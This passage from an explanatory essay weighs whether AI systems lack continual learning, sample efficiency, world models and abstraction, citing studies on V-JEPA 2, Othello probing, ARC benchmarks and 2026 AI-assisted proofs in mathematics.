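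These models were new in the spring of 2026, so current ones may well do better. But that autumn, *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) still described basic problems with memory files. A file grows with experience. If the model has to read all of it for every question, this takes a lot of computation and can make the answers worse, and eventually the file no longer fits in the context.

In November, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues at Apple and UC San Diego compared the two places where an agent can store what it learns, its context and its weights (*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, 2026). They gave a fairly small model 109 tasks in four settings, such as fixing faults in one software project and taking measurements in a simulated laboratory, and scored it on each task before letting it learn from that task. The model succeeded 28.8 percent of the time without any learning,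 49.4 percent with past attempts kept in its context, and 51.6 percent when its weights were trained as well. Keeping past attempts in context helped more than any method of updating the weights alone. However, the model then often skipped checking the details of the current task, and training the weights as well made it more careful again.

Most of the improvement in these experiments therefore came from context. But the tasks mainly rewarded learning how a particular project or set of tools was organized, which falls short of mastering a new field. Approaches that leave the weights unchanged have done less well in other tests. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on a small model. One method, which rewrites the model's instructions, improved its score on financial questions by almost 40 percent. Nearly all of that improvement disappeared when the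 model moved on to biology, so forgetting can happen even when only the instructions change. Methods that trained the model to stay close to its earlier version preserved old knowledge better but were slow to replace outdated facts. Reinforcement learning was best at replacing them, but unreliable rewards easily disrupted it.

Another reply to Byrnes is that developers retrain their models all the time. If each new version learns from the successes and failures of the last, the series of models keeps learning even though no single version does. One commenter on his post suggested that a model could learn a job through its context for a few months, and the developer would then train the results into the next version. This could work for knowledge that every user needs, but it is less suited to teaching an assistant how one company operates. It is also much slower than the way a person learns,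 since a person can avoid repeating a mistake the next day.

Developers could instead update the weights of each customer's copy as it works. *Learning on the Job* (2026) lists the practical obstacles: the computing equipment needed for training, the risk of forgetting, and the performance and safety checks that must be repeated after every update. Lampinen thinks these may be the only obstacles. If so, a combination of notes, looking things up and regular training could be enough once it becomes cheap. He also takes seriously the possibility that something deeper has to change. In brains, short-term and long-term learning overlap and work together, while LLM developers have put a hard boundary between the context and the weights.

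People at the leading companies have disagreed about how serious the problem is. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called it a "huge huge problem" and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with him. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said his company had some evidence that the problem was easier than it looked, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Research published later in the year shows real progress but not a settled solution.

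Part of the difficulty is that people disagree about what would count as a solution. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, now counts learning stored outside the weights, so by its standard an agent that keeps good notes is already a continual learner. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) requires much more. The system must learn throughout a single uninterrupted life, with no resets, and without being told which task it is doing or when the task has changed. Most of the experiments above don't meet this standard. For example, Dohare and colleagues reset part of the network for each new pair of pictures, and Mirtaheri and colleagues reset their model's environment for every attempt.

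### How much practice a learner needs

Driving is the usual example of how quickly people learn. A teenager in California needs about 50 hours of supervised practice before taking the test, or 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles, over 130,000 times as far.

The comparison is unfair to Waymo in two ways. The 200 million miles are the total its cars have driven, not the distance they needed to become competent. The company also needs its cars to be very safe, while drivers with 50 hours of experience have a lot of accidents.

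AlphaStar is a cleaner example because DeepMind used the games to train it. Before AlphaStar played StarCraft II at the highest human level in 2019, it learned to imitate players from 971,000 recorded human games. At ten minutes a game, watching them all without sleeping would take a person more than 18 years. AlphaStar then improved by playing against a league of other versions of itself, which gave it far more practice than any human champion has had.

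Machines don't always need so much practice. In 2021, researchers at Tsinghua University and UC Berkeley modified MuZero to make EfficientZero, which played each of 26 Atari games for the equivalent of two hours. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester with about two hours of practice scores 100, its average was about 190. A few extremely high scores raised that average a lot, and on the median game it was only slightly better than the tester. MuZero had used 50,000 times as much play on each game, though it also reached much higher scores.

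Most of the improvement came from learning more from each moment of play. EfficientZero predicted what would happen next, in its internal representation of the game, and compared the prediction with what happened. This let it learn from every screen, even when the score hadn't changed. Such a world model can also keep learning once the system is in use. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes one that adjusts during planning when, for instance, an object turns out to be lighter than expected.

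The obvious objection to these comparisons is that the human already knows a lot before starting the task. A 16-year-old learner driver has been awake for nearly 90,000 hours and already knows how objects move, what a pedestrian is likely to do and what a stop sign means. Evolution also supplied eyes, reflexes and a brain suited to learning such things. A network that starts with random weights has to learn all of this from the driving data.

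Evolution cannot have supplied much detail, though. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which would fit in 750 megabytes, and cars are too recent for us to have evolved to drive them. Evolution's main contribution may have been a very good learning algorithm, in which case people could have an ingredient that machines lack.

A fairer comparison is between a person and a network that already has broad training. Gato's earlier training, for example, made it much quicker to learn a new way of stacking blocks, and an LLM can pick up a card game from a single explanation. But Lampinen finds that LLMs still don't learn a completely new subject as efficiently or reliably as one would hope after so much training. Since LLMs have read far more than any person, a lack of prior learning can't explain this part of the gap.

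### Do we know that either one is missing?

One of the three conditions for knowing that an ingredient is missing is that current systems lack it, and this is the condition continual learning comes closest to meeting. Most deployed models do not retain new learning in their weights, and the substitutes recover only part of what an agent could learn on the job.

AGI plausibly requires continual learning, but this depends on what AGI has to do. Hendrycks and colleagues include storing long-term memories in their definition, so AGI as they define it needs at least that ability. If AGI only has to do most office jobs, a system that already knows nearly everything may have much less to learn than a new employee does. Byrnes himself estimates that someone who had read as much code as an LLM, which would take about a century without a break, could do many day-long programming tasks without learning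 anything new. Lampinen doubts that continual learning is strictly necessary for any particular goal.

The evidence is weakest on whether current methods could supply this ingredient. Byrnes argues that training by imitation and then freezing the weights will never be enough, but he expects somebody to invent real continual learning eventually, and he says his argument does not rule out LLMs leading to superintelligence. Rehearsal, reinforcement learning during use and continual backpropagation all change the weights, and they are modest extensions of methods developers already use. Nobody has shown whether they can work in the largest models over years of use. Sutton, a strong critic of LLMs, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, according to Sequoia Capital's summary of the interview. If he is right, researchers already have much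 of this ingredient but have not yet put it to use.

The case is weaker for sample efficiency on all three counts. AlphaStar shows that a system can learn very inefficiently and still reach the highest human level at a hard task if it gets enough practice. Efficiency is essential only where practice is scarce, as in a new scientific field or an unprecedented emergency. Current systems learn some things much more slowly than people do and others about as quickly. EfficientZero greatly reduced the amount of practice needed by improving an existing method.

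## World models and physical skill

A world model is an internal representation used to predict how a situation will change, including in response to actions. Having one helped EfficientZero learn quickly, and it also lets an agent plan. Someone moving a sofa through a narrow doorway can imagine tilting it, turning it or taking off its legs, and reject the ideas that won't work before lifting anything. Similarly, an agent can consider several actions, predict the result of each, and carry out the one that should bring it closest to its goal. AlphaZero and MuZero planned their moves, but in games, which are far simpler environments than a kitchen.

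Yann LeCun thinks that LLMs have no such model of the physical world and that training on text will never give them one. After 12 years as chief AI scientist at Meta, he left to build world models at his own company, AMI, as Dina reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026).

### The case against text

LeCun thinks people overrate LLMs because the models are good with language. In an April 2026 lecture, he said that such systems "fool us into thinking they are smart", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

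Part of his case, reported in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, is that a four-year-old has taken in as much data through sight, or through touch if the child is blind, as the biggest LLM has from text. In slides from September 2025, LeCun (2025) put an LLM's training text at 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of 3 bytes each, or 90 trillion bytes. A four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours would match that by taking in about 1.6 million bytes a second.

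This shows that text is not the only plentiful source of data. But bytes are a poor measure of what a child learns, because at that rate an hour of looking at the ceiling would count for nearly 6 billion bytes.

LeCun also argues that the method behind LLMs does not carry over to video. A model can give a probability to every possible next word because the list of words is limited, but it cannot do this for every possible next frame of a video, and much of what each frame shows is unpredictable. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports his view that video generators get around this by inventing plausible details.

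Those details can look convincing but be of little use to an agent. Google's Genie 3 turns a written description into a realistic world that an agent can explore. But Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that agents can spend only a few minutes in these worlds and can do little besides walk and jump.

### Predicting the important parts

LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It predicts a compressed representation of the missing part of a scene, or of what comes next, and leaves out details that nobody could predict. In a video of a ball rolling across a lawn, it should predict where the ball is going but not the position of every blade of grass.

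Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe the largest test of this idea that LeCun worked on at Meta. During training, a program hides patches of a video. A network called the encoder turns the visible part into lists of numbers, and a second network, the predictor, uses them to predict the numbers for the hidden patches. A copy of the encoder that sees the whole video supplies the right answers. Training reduces the total difference between the two:

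loss = Σ |predicted number − actual number|

If the predictor gives 0.3 and 0.7 for a patch and the answers are 0.2 and 0.9, the loss is 0.1 + 0.2, or 0.3.

The encoder could make prediction easy by giving the same numbers for every video, but the representation would then be useless. To prevent this, Assran and colleagues adjust the copy only by letting its weights slowly follow those of the main encoder.

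V-JEPA 2 learned in this way from more than a million hours of internet video. It could then fill in missing parts of a scene but had no information about how a robot's actions would change one. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm video and a record of the arm's movements. The recordings included failures, and nobody labelled the tasks or gave the system a reward. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, highlights this second stage because so little robot data made the model useful for planning.

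A person gives the robot a task by showing it a picture of the desired result. The system generates hundreds of possible movements, predicts the representation each would lead to, and measures its distance from the picture's representation. If the picture's representation is (6, 5), a movement predicted to lead to (4, 5) is 2 away, while one predicted to lead to (3, 8) is 3 + 3, or 6, away, so the first is better. The system then generates more movements like the best ones and evaluates those in the same way. After several rounds, it makes one movement and observes the scene again.

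Assran and colleagues tried this in two laboratories that were not in the training data and compared it with Octo, a robot-control model that learns by imitating recorded movements. Each percentage comes from 20 attempts, so small differences mean little.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a target | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
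| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

They also tested Cosmos, a model that generates video, as a planner in one of the laboratories. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement and never picked up and placed either object. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and succeeded 80 percent of the time with the cup and 50 percent with the box. This supports LeCun's view that generating a whole picture is a wasteful way to plan. However, nobody had previously reported using Cosmos to control a robot, and a team with more practice might have got better results.

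V-JEPA 2 is still far from being able to clear a table. For the pick-and-place tasks, people had to supply pictures of the intermediate steps as well as the final one. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. Longer plans are difficult because errors build up with each predicted step and the number of possible plans grows very quickly. With ten choices at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans.

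### Can a model learn the board from a list of moves?

*MetaOthello* (2026) distinguishes two senses of "world model". One is an internal representation of the current situation, such as where the pieces are on a board. The other is a model that predicts the result of an action, which V-JEPA 2 uses to plan. The best-known evidence that predicting text-like sequences can produce a world model concerns the first sense.

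Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change color. The researchers trained the model only on lists of moves, such as "C5", from 20 million games of random legal play, without giving it the rules or any description of the board.

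The model's top predicted move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To check whether it had memorized games, Li and colleagues trained another model on games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on games with all four openings was still only 0.02 percent.

They then tested whether the model represented the board internally by training a probe, a small separate network, to predict from the model's internal numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe got about 1.7 percent of squares wrong, compared with about 26 percent for probes of an untrained model.

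A probe can work well even if the model doesn't use the information it detects. To test whether the model does, Li and colleagues changed its internal numbers until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed color. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, with an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 without the change. The method worked even for boards that could never arise in a real game.

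*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the remaining worry that a complicated probe might be calculating the board itself. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely addressed this with a much simpler probe, which only adds up weighted numbers. The model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white, and a simple probe looking for that distinction identified 99.6 percent of squares correctly. Late in the game, however, the model often worked out the legal moves before it had worked out the whole board, so it seems to use shortcuts as well.

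The result has held up well. A probe could get many squares right just by tracking who placed each disc and ignoring later changes of color. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) used that shortcut's score as a baseline and found that the simple probe still closed 92 percent of the gap between it and a perfect score. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured the total probability the model gave to illegal moves, rather than checking only its most likely move. That total stayed low for most of the game but rose to about 7 percent near the end.

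### Good directions from a bad map

Predicting well does not always produce such a sound model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. They trained one model on shortest routes and another on random wandering. Nearly all the turns the models suggested were possible, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97 percent of the time. A probe could usually identify which intersection the taxi had reached.

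Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the models recognized a place when they reached it by a different route. Two taxis at the same intersection with the same destination have the same possible routes ahead of them, however they got there. The shortest-route model scored 0.10 out of 1 on this test, and the random-route model scored 0.50. The researchers also reconstructed a map from the random-route model's directions, and it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Correct directions with random mistakes added at the model's error rate produced a much better map, so occasional random mistakes could not explain the result.

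The faulty map mattered when the researchers forced the taxi off its chosen route:

| Turns replaced by a random legal turn | Valid routes, shortest-route model | Valid routes, random-route model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The difference between the two navigation models helps reconcile this study with the Othello experiment. Vafa and colleagues also tested two of Li and colleagues' Othello models. The one trained on random games had a sound representation of the board, while the one trained on championship games did not. Random games and journeys include many situations that experts avoid, so predicting them depends more on learning how the whole board or city fits together.

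Changing the training method can help too. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a transformer on the random journeys to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. This is close to LeCun's idea of predicting representations. With detours at 75 percent of turns, it gave valid routes 95 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for a standard transformer trained for equally long. Its map was also better, though it still had mistakes. The same change made little difference to an ordinary language model's scores.

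A similar dispute has arisen over physics. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted the positions of planets well. When it was trained further to predict the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for different sets of data. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the problem to how positions were given to the earlier model, as thousands of separate labels with no sign of which were close together. Liu and colleagues gave their transformer ordinary coordinates, added noise during training, and let it see only the last few positions. It then learned to represent Newton's forces. The failure was therefore not a limit of transformers in general, but Liu and colleagues had the help of already knowing which law they hoped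 to find, which a researcher studying something new would lack.

All of these models are small and specialized, so the results may not apply to LLMs. The 2024 study also tested LLMs on puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one answer. But when two sets of clues left the same seating plans possible, it often gave different answers for each set about which further clues would be consistent. GPT-4 is old, and newer models may do better, but the test is a good reason not to infer a coherent world model from correct answers alone.

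The Othello model has a world model in the first of the two senses, so it is wrong to claim that a system trained to predict sequences cannot have one. None of these experiments tested LeCun's narrower claim that LLMs cannot predict the physical results of actions well enough to plan.

### House cats and office work

LeCun's favorite evidence comes from everyday physical skill. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) compares self-driving systems with a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours. His 2025 slides add a ten-year-old who can clear the table and fill the dishwasher without practice, and a house cat that can plan complicated movements. He contrasts them with AI systems that pass the bar exam and prove theorems. This is Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy are often hard for machines, and vice versa.

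Driving has become a weaker example because Waymo's cars already carry passengers without a driver in some cities, which is most of what people once doubted a machine could do. In July 2026, LeCun could still say that no car was level 5, meaning able to drive itself anywhere a person could. The teenager's head start from years of earlier experience does not weaken LeCun's argument, because he thinks this experience builds the world model.

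Housework is a better example for him. He said at the same event that there were still no domestic robots, presumably meaning robots that can do general housework. But the reason may be a lack of data rather than ideas. Transformer reports that start-ups are paying people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do laundry, because such video is much harder to find than text. If training on enough of this video produces a robot that can clear a table, then physical skill was not a missing ingredient in the strict sense.

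An AI might also do all intellectual work without a body. LeCun accepts that machines can prove theorems, which doesn't require physical skills such as loading a dishwasher. By Hendrycks and colleagues' definition or Alexander's, a system could be an AGI and still be worse than a cat at jumping.

LeCun has a reasonable answer, because his proposal is about learning from the senses and planning, neither of which requires a body. V-JEPA 2 learned almost everything from existing videos. In slides from April, LeCun (2026) describes a general design in which a world model predicts the consequences of imagined actions and a search chooses among them, within safety limits. Predicting consequences also matters in tasks that aren't physical, such as planning a product launch. Transformer reports that supporters of world models suspect a poor grasp of cause and effect is why LLMs are unreliable on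 long tasks.

That would make world models important for office work too, but there is little evidence for this. LLMs have become much better at long tasks without adopting LeCun's design. They can also learn a good deal about physical things from text, as Anthropic's newest model showed by designing working electronic devices. If LeCun is right, progress on long tasks should stall where a plan depends on consequences that nobody has written about. V-JEPA 2 has not tested this, because moving a cup across a table is too different from running a project.

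Even if LLMs need a world model of this kind, supplying one may not require a completely new kind of AI. V-JEPA 2 is built from transformers and learns by predicting missing parts of its data. It also improves with scale. More video, a larger network, longer training and sharper, longer clips raised its average score on six recognition tests by a total of 4 points, to 88.2 percent. Assran and colleagues also connected it to an LLM, and the combined system could answer questions about videos.

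## Abstraction and new ideas

An agent that could predict the result of any action would still have to think of the right action, and sometimes nobody has thought of it before. Many sceptics believe that current AI systems can only recombine ideas from their training data and cannot form new abstractions, meaning general ideas that cover many particular cases. One of Alexander's readers had something like this in mind in 2021 when asking for a program that could invent a game.

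Almost every new idea contains old ones, so the claim needs a way to tell recombination from something more.

### Between the data, past it and away from it

In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a geometric way to make the distinction. Suppose someone measures the temperature at several points along a straight road through a field. Estimating the temperature between two of those points is interpolation, and estimating it further along the road is extrapolation. Ord coined "hyperpolation" for estimating it out in the field, in a direction the measurements don't cover.

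The exact definitions use weighted sums of the data points, with weights that add up to 1. Take two measurements, at (0, 0) and (4, 0):

- The point (3, 0) is ¼ of the first plus ¾ of the second. All the weights are between 0 and 1, so this is interpolation.
- The point (6, 0) is −½ of the first plus 1½ of the second. It needs weights outside that range, so this is extrapolation.
- No weights at all give (3, 2), because both measurements have 0 as their second number. This is hyperpolation.

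Ord uses the example of a lamp near a wall to show that it is possible to say something useful about a direction with no data. The edge of the patch of light on the wall is a curve called a hyperbola, which in the simplest case has the formula √(x² + 1). Replacing the 1 with y² gives √(x² + y²), which is the distance from a central point and describes a cone. The wall slices through a cone of light that fills the room. Someone who has seen only the wall but realizes this can predict the shape of the light on a table or on a book held up in the air.

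Infinitely many other shapes would also fit the curve. The cone is a good guess because it is simpler than the slice, with one fewer arbitrary number in its formula. Ord thinks that much creative work in science and art is like this, and that the AI systems of 2024 were bad at it. He cited as suggestive evidence that they had apparently produced no new results in mathematics or science.

He also noticed an exception in programs that could turn a photograph into a short film, which means predicting what happens in time from data with no time in it. They had learned to extend a still image because their training data paired opening frames with what followed. Developers can therefore sometimes train a system to hyperpolate.

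The claim that neural networks "only interpolate" is false if taken literally. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) shows that when data has many dimensions, a new example almost never lies between the old ones unless the number of old ones grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For example, suppose a picture has 100 independent features, and each has a 95 percent chance of being within the range seen in training. The chance that all 100 are is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent, and a picture has to meet at least that condition to lie between the others. Networks that recognize new photographs are going beyond their data in this sense, though usually not very far.

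### The case for explicit symbols

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks are bad at learning rules that apply to every input. In one experiment, he trained simple networks to copy binary numbers but showed them only even ones, such as 0110 and 1010. A person would see that the output is always the same as the input. But when given the odd number 0111, the networks output 0110. Each digit of the output had its own weights, and since the last digit had always been 0 in training, its weights had been set to produce 0 whatever the input.

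This is a failure of hyperpolation, because all the training examples had the same last digit. Marcus thinks the network fails because it lacks the rule that the person has, which contains a variable: "for any x, answer x". Ordinary computer programs handle variables perfectly, so he and others want to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, an approach called neuro-symbolic AI.

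Modern LLMs are much better with variables than those networks were, and they can write and run a program when a task needs exact rules. Marcus could reasonably count such a system as the combination he asked for. But developers built it by giving LLMs access to ordinary software, which is a much smaller change than many people expected when he said deep learning needed something else.

### A small puzzle

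François Chollet's version of the claim is easier to test. Since he defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, he wanted problems for which nobody could have practised. His benchmark, ARC, shows a few pairs of colored grids, each with an input and an output, and asks for the output of a new input. Here is a very small puzzle of the same kind, with R, B and G for red, blue and green:

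```
Example 1        Example 2        Test
R R .   R R .    G . .   B . .    R . G   ? ? ?
. . .   . . .    . . B   . . B    . . G   ? ? ?
. B .   . R .    . . B   . . B    B . G   ? ? ?
```

"Everything takes the color of the largest shape" fits both examples. In the test, the green line is largest, so the red and blue squares turn green. Two other rules fit only the first example. "Blue turns red" fails on the second because the blue squares stay blue, and "Everything takes the color of the highest shape" fails because the green square is highest but turns blue.

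The puzzle requires only ideas such as "shape" and "largest", which Chollet assumes everybody has. Real ARC grids can be as large as 30 by 30. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues explain in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) that a solver gets two attempts and has to get every square right.

### From near zero to over 90 percent

AI systems scored below 20 percent on ARC for its first five years. In a 2024 competition that limited entrants' computing power, the best reached about 55 percent. At the end of that year, OpenAI's o3 did far better but cost about $4,500 a puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 percent at less than $12 a puzzle, although Vahdati and colleagues attribute much of the saving to running fewer attempts in parallel.

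Chollet and his colleagues had meanwhile released a harder version. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grids but requires several steps in sequence, or rules that change with the context. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the goal as well as how to reach it. These were the scores in February 2026:

| | ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | ARC-AGI-3 preview (2025) |
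|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI score | Over 96% | 84.6% | 12.6% |
| Cost per puzzle | $7.17 | $13.62 | – |
| Best score with limited computing power | 55.5% | 24% | – |
| People | 77% for an average online worker | 60% for an average test-taker | Most players finished their games |

The human score of 100 percent often quoted for all three versions is what a panel of people can solve between them. The best AI systems had already scored higher than the average individual on both grid versions. The 12.6 percent for the games is harder to compare, because it measures how efficiently a system used its moves rather than how many games it finished. All these figures predate the current generation of models.

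Vahdati and colleagues report that scores typically fall by a factor of two or three from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2, whether a system uses neural networks, explicit programs or both. They conclude that all these methods share a fundamental weakness at combining rules. The evidence is good for the smaller systems. It is also awkward for Marcus, because explicit symbols did not prevent the drop. But the score of the best system in their survey, Gemini 3 Deep Think, fell only from about 96 to 85 percent, and its cost per puzzle less than doubled. This smaller drop looks more like the effect of a harder test than of a fundamental limit.

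### Abstraction or search?

Many of the successful systems propose a rule, try it on the examples, and revise it until it fits. Critics object that this is search rather than insight. Suppose a program has a menu of 50 basic operations, such as "rotate" or "find the largest shape". It can try all 50 one-step rules and all 2,500 two-step rules almost instantly. Most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles need only one or two steps, so such a program could solve many of them without understanding them. There are more than 312 million five-step rules, which is why ARC-AGI-2 is harder to solve this way.

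In such a program, the person who put "find the largest shape" on the menu did the abstracting. A system that lacked the idea would need to build it from simpler ones. The winning systems in the 2025 competition avoided this problem partly by training on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles, so they were more likely to have seen the ideas they needed before.

However, CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 weights, is evidence on the other side. It learns from each individual puzzle by looking for a short description of it, and it solved between 20 and 34 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles it attempted. It had no vast training set from which to remember similar puzzles. Looking for a short description is close to what Ord does when he prefers the cone to the more complicated shapes that fit the same curve.

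People also search by trying rules and rejecting them, as anyone working through the small puzzle above probably did. A correct rule works equally well however the solver found it, so for predicting what AI can do, the method matters only if it affects which problems the AI can solve. It does when there are too many possibilities to try or no way to check them. ARC puzzles can be checked, because a wrong rule usually fails on the examples. Vahdati and colleagues estimate that even the cheapest leading models cost 20 to 40 times as much per puzzle as a person's effort, but these prices are falling so quickly that they are a weak reason to expect a permanent limit.

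### The mathematics of 2026

Open problems in mathematics are a stricter test than ARC because nobody knows the solutions, so they can't be in the training data. In autumn 2026, AI systems solved several of the most famous ones, so the evidence Ord relied on in 2024 no longer holds. The systems invented more in some cases than in others.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth flow could "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. In September, OpenAI proved that it can when an outside force pushes on the fluid. Quanta Magazine explains that mathematicians had sometimes used awkward forces to make fluids behave strangely, but the official version of the problem requires a smooth force.

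Much of the strategy for problems like this came from people. Around the same time, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced blowup for several related equations. According to *Finite-time blowup*, on Quomodocumque, they were inspired by earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa and used LLMs heavily to get the details right. The mathematician Terence Tao thought the method was, in principle, not far from one that would work for Navier–Stokes. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved a stronger result than OpenAI's, without the outside force.

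It is hard to say how much of OpenAI's own proof was original. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that mathematicians were exchanging rumors about where the proof came from, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) reports that Tao had warned a few days earlier that a company might run an enormous private search and solve a problem while adding almost nothing to mathematics. Of the three famous proofs, this one is the weakest evidence of a new idea, though working out the details was an achievement no one else had managed.

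The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about problems made of many small constraints. One example is coloring a map so that each region's color determines the color of each neighbor, with a different rule at every border. The conjecture implies that when some coloring satisfies 99 percent of the rules, finding one that satisfies even 1 percent can take impractically long. OpenAI released a proof in October, with a version that a computer can check.

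Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, read the paper the same night. In messages that Aaronson (2026) published in *The Mathocalypse*, she said that it "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of storing information with enough repetition to reveal errors. This one was neither of the two standard codes, and it was built up from smaller versions of itself in a way she called "alien craziness". She also said the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. These were first impressions, but she knew the field well enough to recognise a recombination of familiar methods.

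People had been getting close to proving the conjecture on their own. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students had already used a new code of their own to prove a weaker relative of it. When they heard rumors of OpenAI's proof in September, they rushed out a 95-page draft in three days. So people could also find a new construction, but OpenAI's system found one that gave a stronger result.

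### How Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is, roughly, the claim that prime numbers are spread out as evenly as if they had been placed at random. If each number x had a probability of 1/ln x of being prime, there would be about 78,627 primes up to a million. The actual count is 78,498, which is 129 fewer. The hypothesis implies that the difference for primes up to N never grows much faster than the square root of N, which is 1,000 when N is a million.

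AI systems worked toward the proof in stages. The hypothesis can also be stated as the claim that all the "zeros" of a certain function lie on one line. In August, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Claude raised the minimum share of zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent. In October, OpenAI's system proved that no zero is more than a certain distance from the line. Alpöge, working with Claude, completed the proof in November.

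Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge planned to combine two quite different ideas that both appeared in a simplified version of the problem, and he worked out where to apply them in the real problem. Claude then made dozens of suggestions that astonished him.

His main example concerns an argument Sergei Stepanov used for a similar problem about polynomials. Stepanov's method relies on multiplicity, or how many times over an expression equals zero at a point. For instance, (x − 3)² is zero twice over at x = 3, which calculus can detect because the expression's rate of change is also zero there. Whole numbers have no rate of change, so the method seemed not to carry over to primes. Alpöge and Claude replaced it with a chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which imitates one unit of multiplicity.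 Claude suggested that a sum over the numbers up to X needed a chain of √X links, or a thousand links when X is a million.

On this account, a person chose the direction and Claude supplied most of the later ideas. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which gives him a reason to praise its model, but he also had a reason to emphasize his own part. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also says that this proof seems to have needed an expert's guidance, unlike other recent AI results. The number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), writes in *Initial Thoughts on RH* that he does not know how to judge Alpöge's achievement, but suspects that it reflects both skill with AI systems and access to better ones.

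Outside experts cannot yet say how much of the argument is new. One told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person". According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio observed that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which suggests that it recombines existing ideas on a large scale. In a March interview that Williams quotes, Tao said mathematicians prize this problem because a solution would need either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between areas that had seemed unrelated. By that standard, a combination of old ideas can count as a new idea if it makes such a connection.

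Whether an idea counts as new also depends on how closely one looks. Every proof, even the most original human one, is a combination of elementary logical steps, so a critic can always call a new construction a recombination. Ord's definition doesn't settle the matter, because nobody knows how to map the ideas an LLM has absorbed and check whether √X theta lifts lie between them.

A better objection is that AI companies can announce the problems their systems solve and say little about the others. OpenAI's October release contained hundreds of results, and the problems behind them may have been the ones that happened to suit AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, thinks this was a fair concern about earlier results but not about the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance as the problem to watch.

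The claim that current systems can never produce a new idea is therefore no longer credible. A weaker claim is that they can do so only when given a precise question and a reliable way to check the answer.

### Questions that people chose

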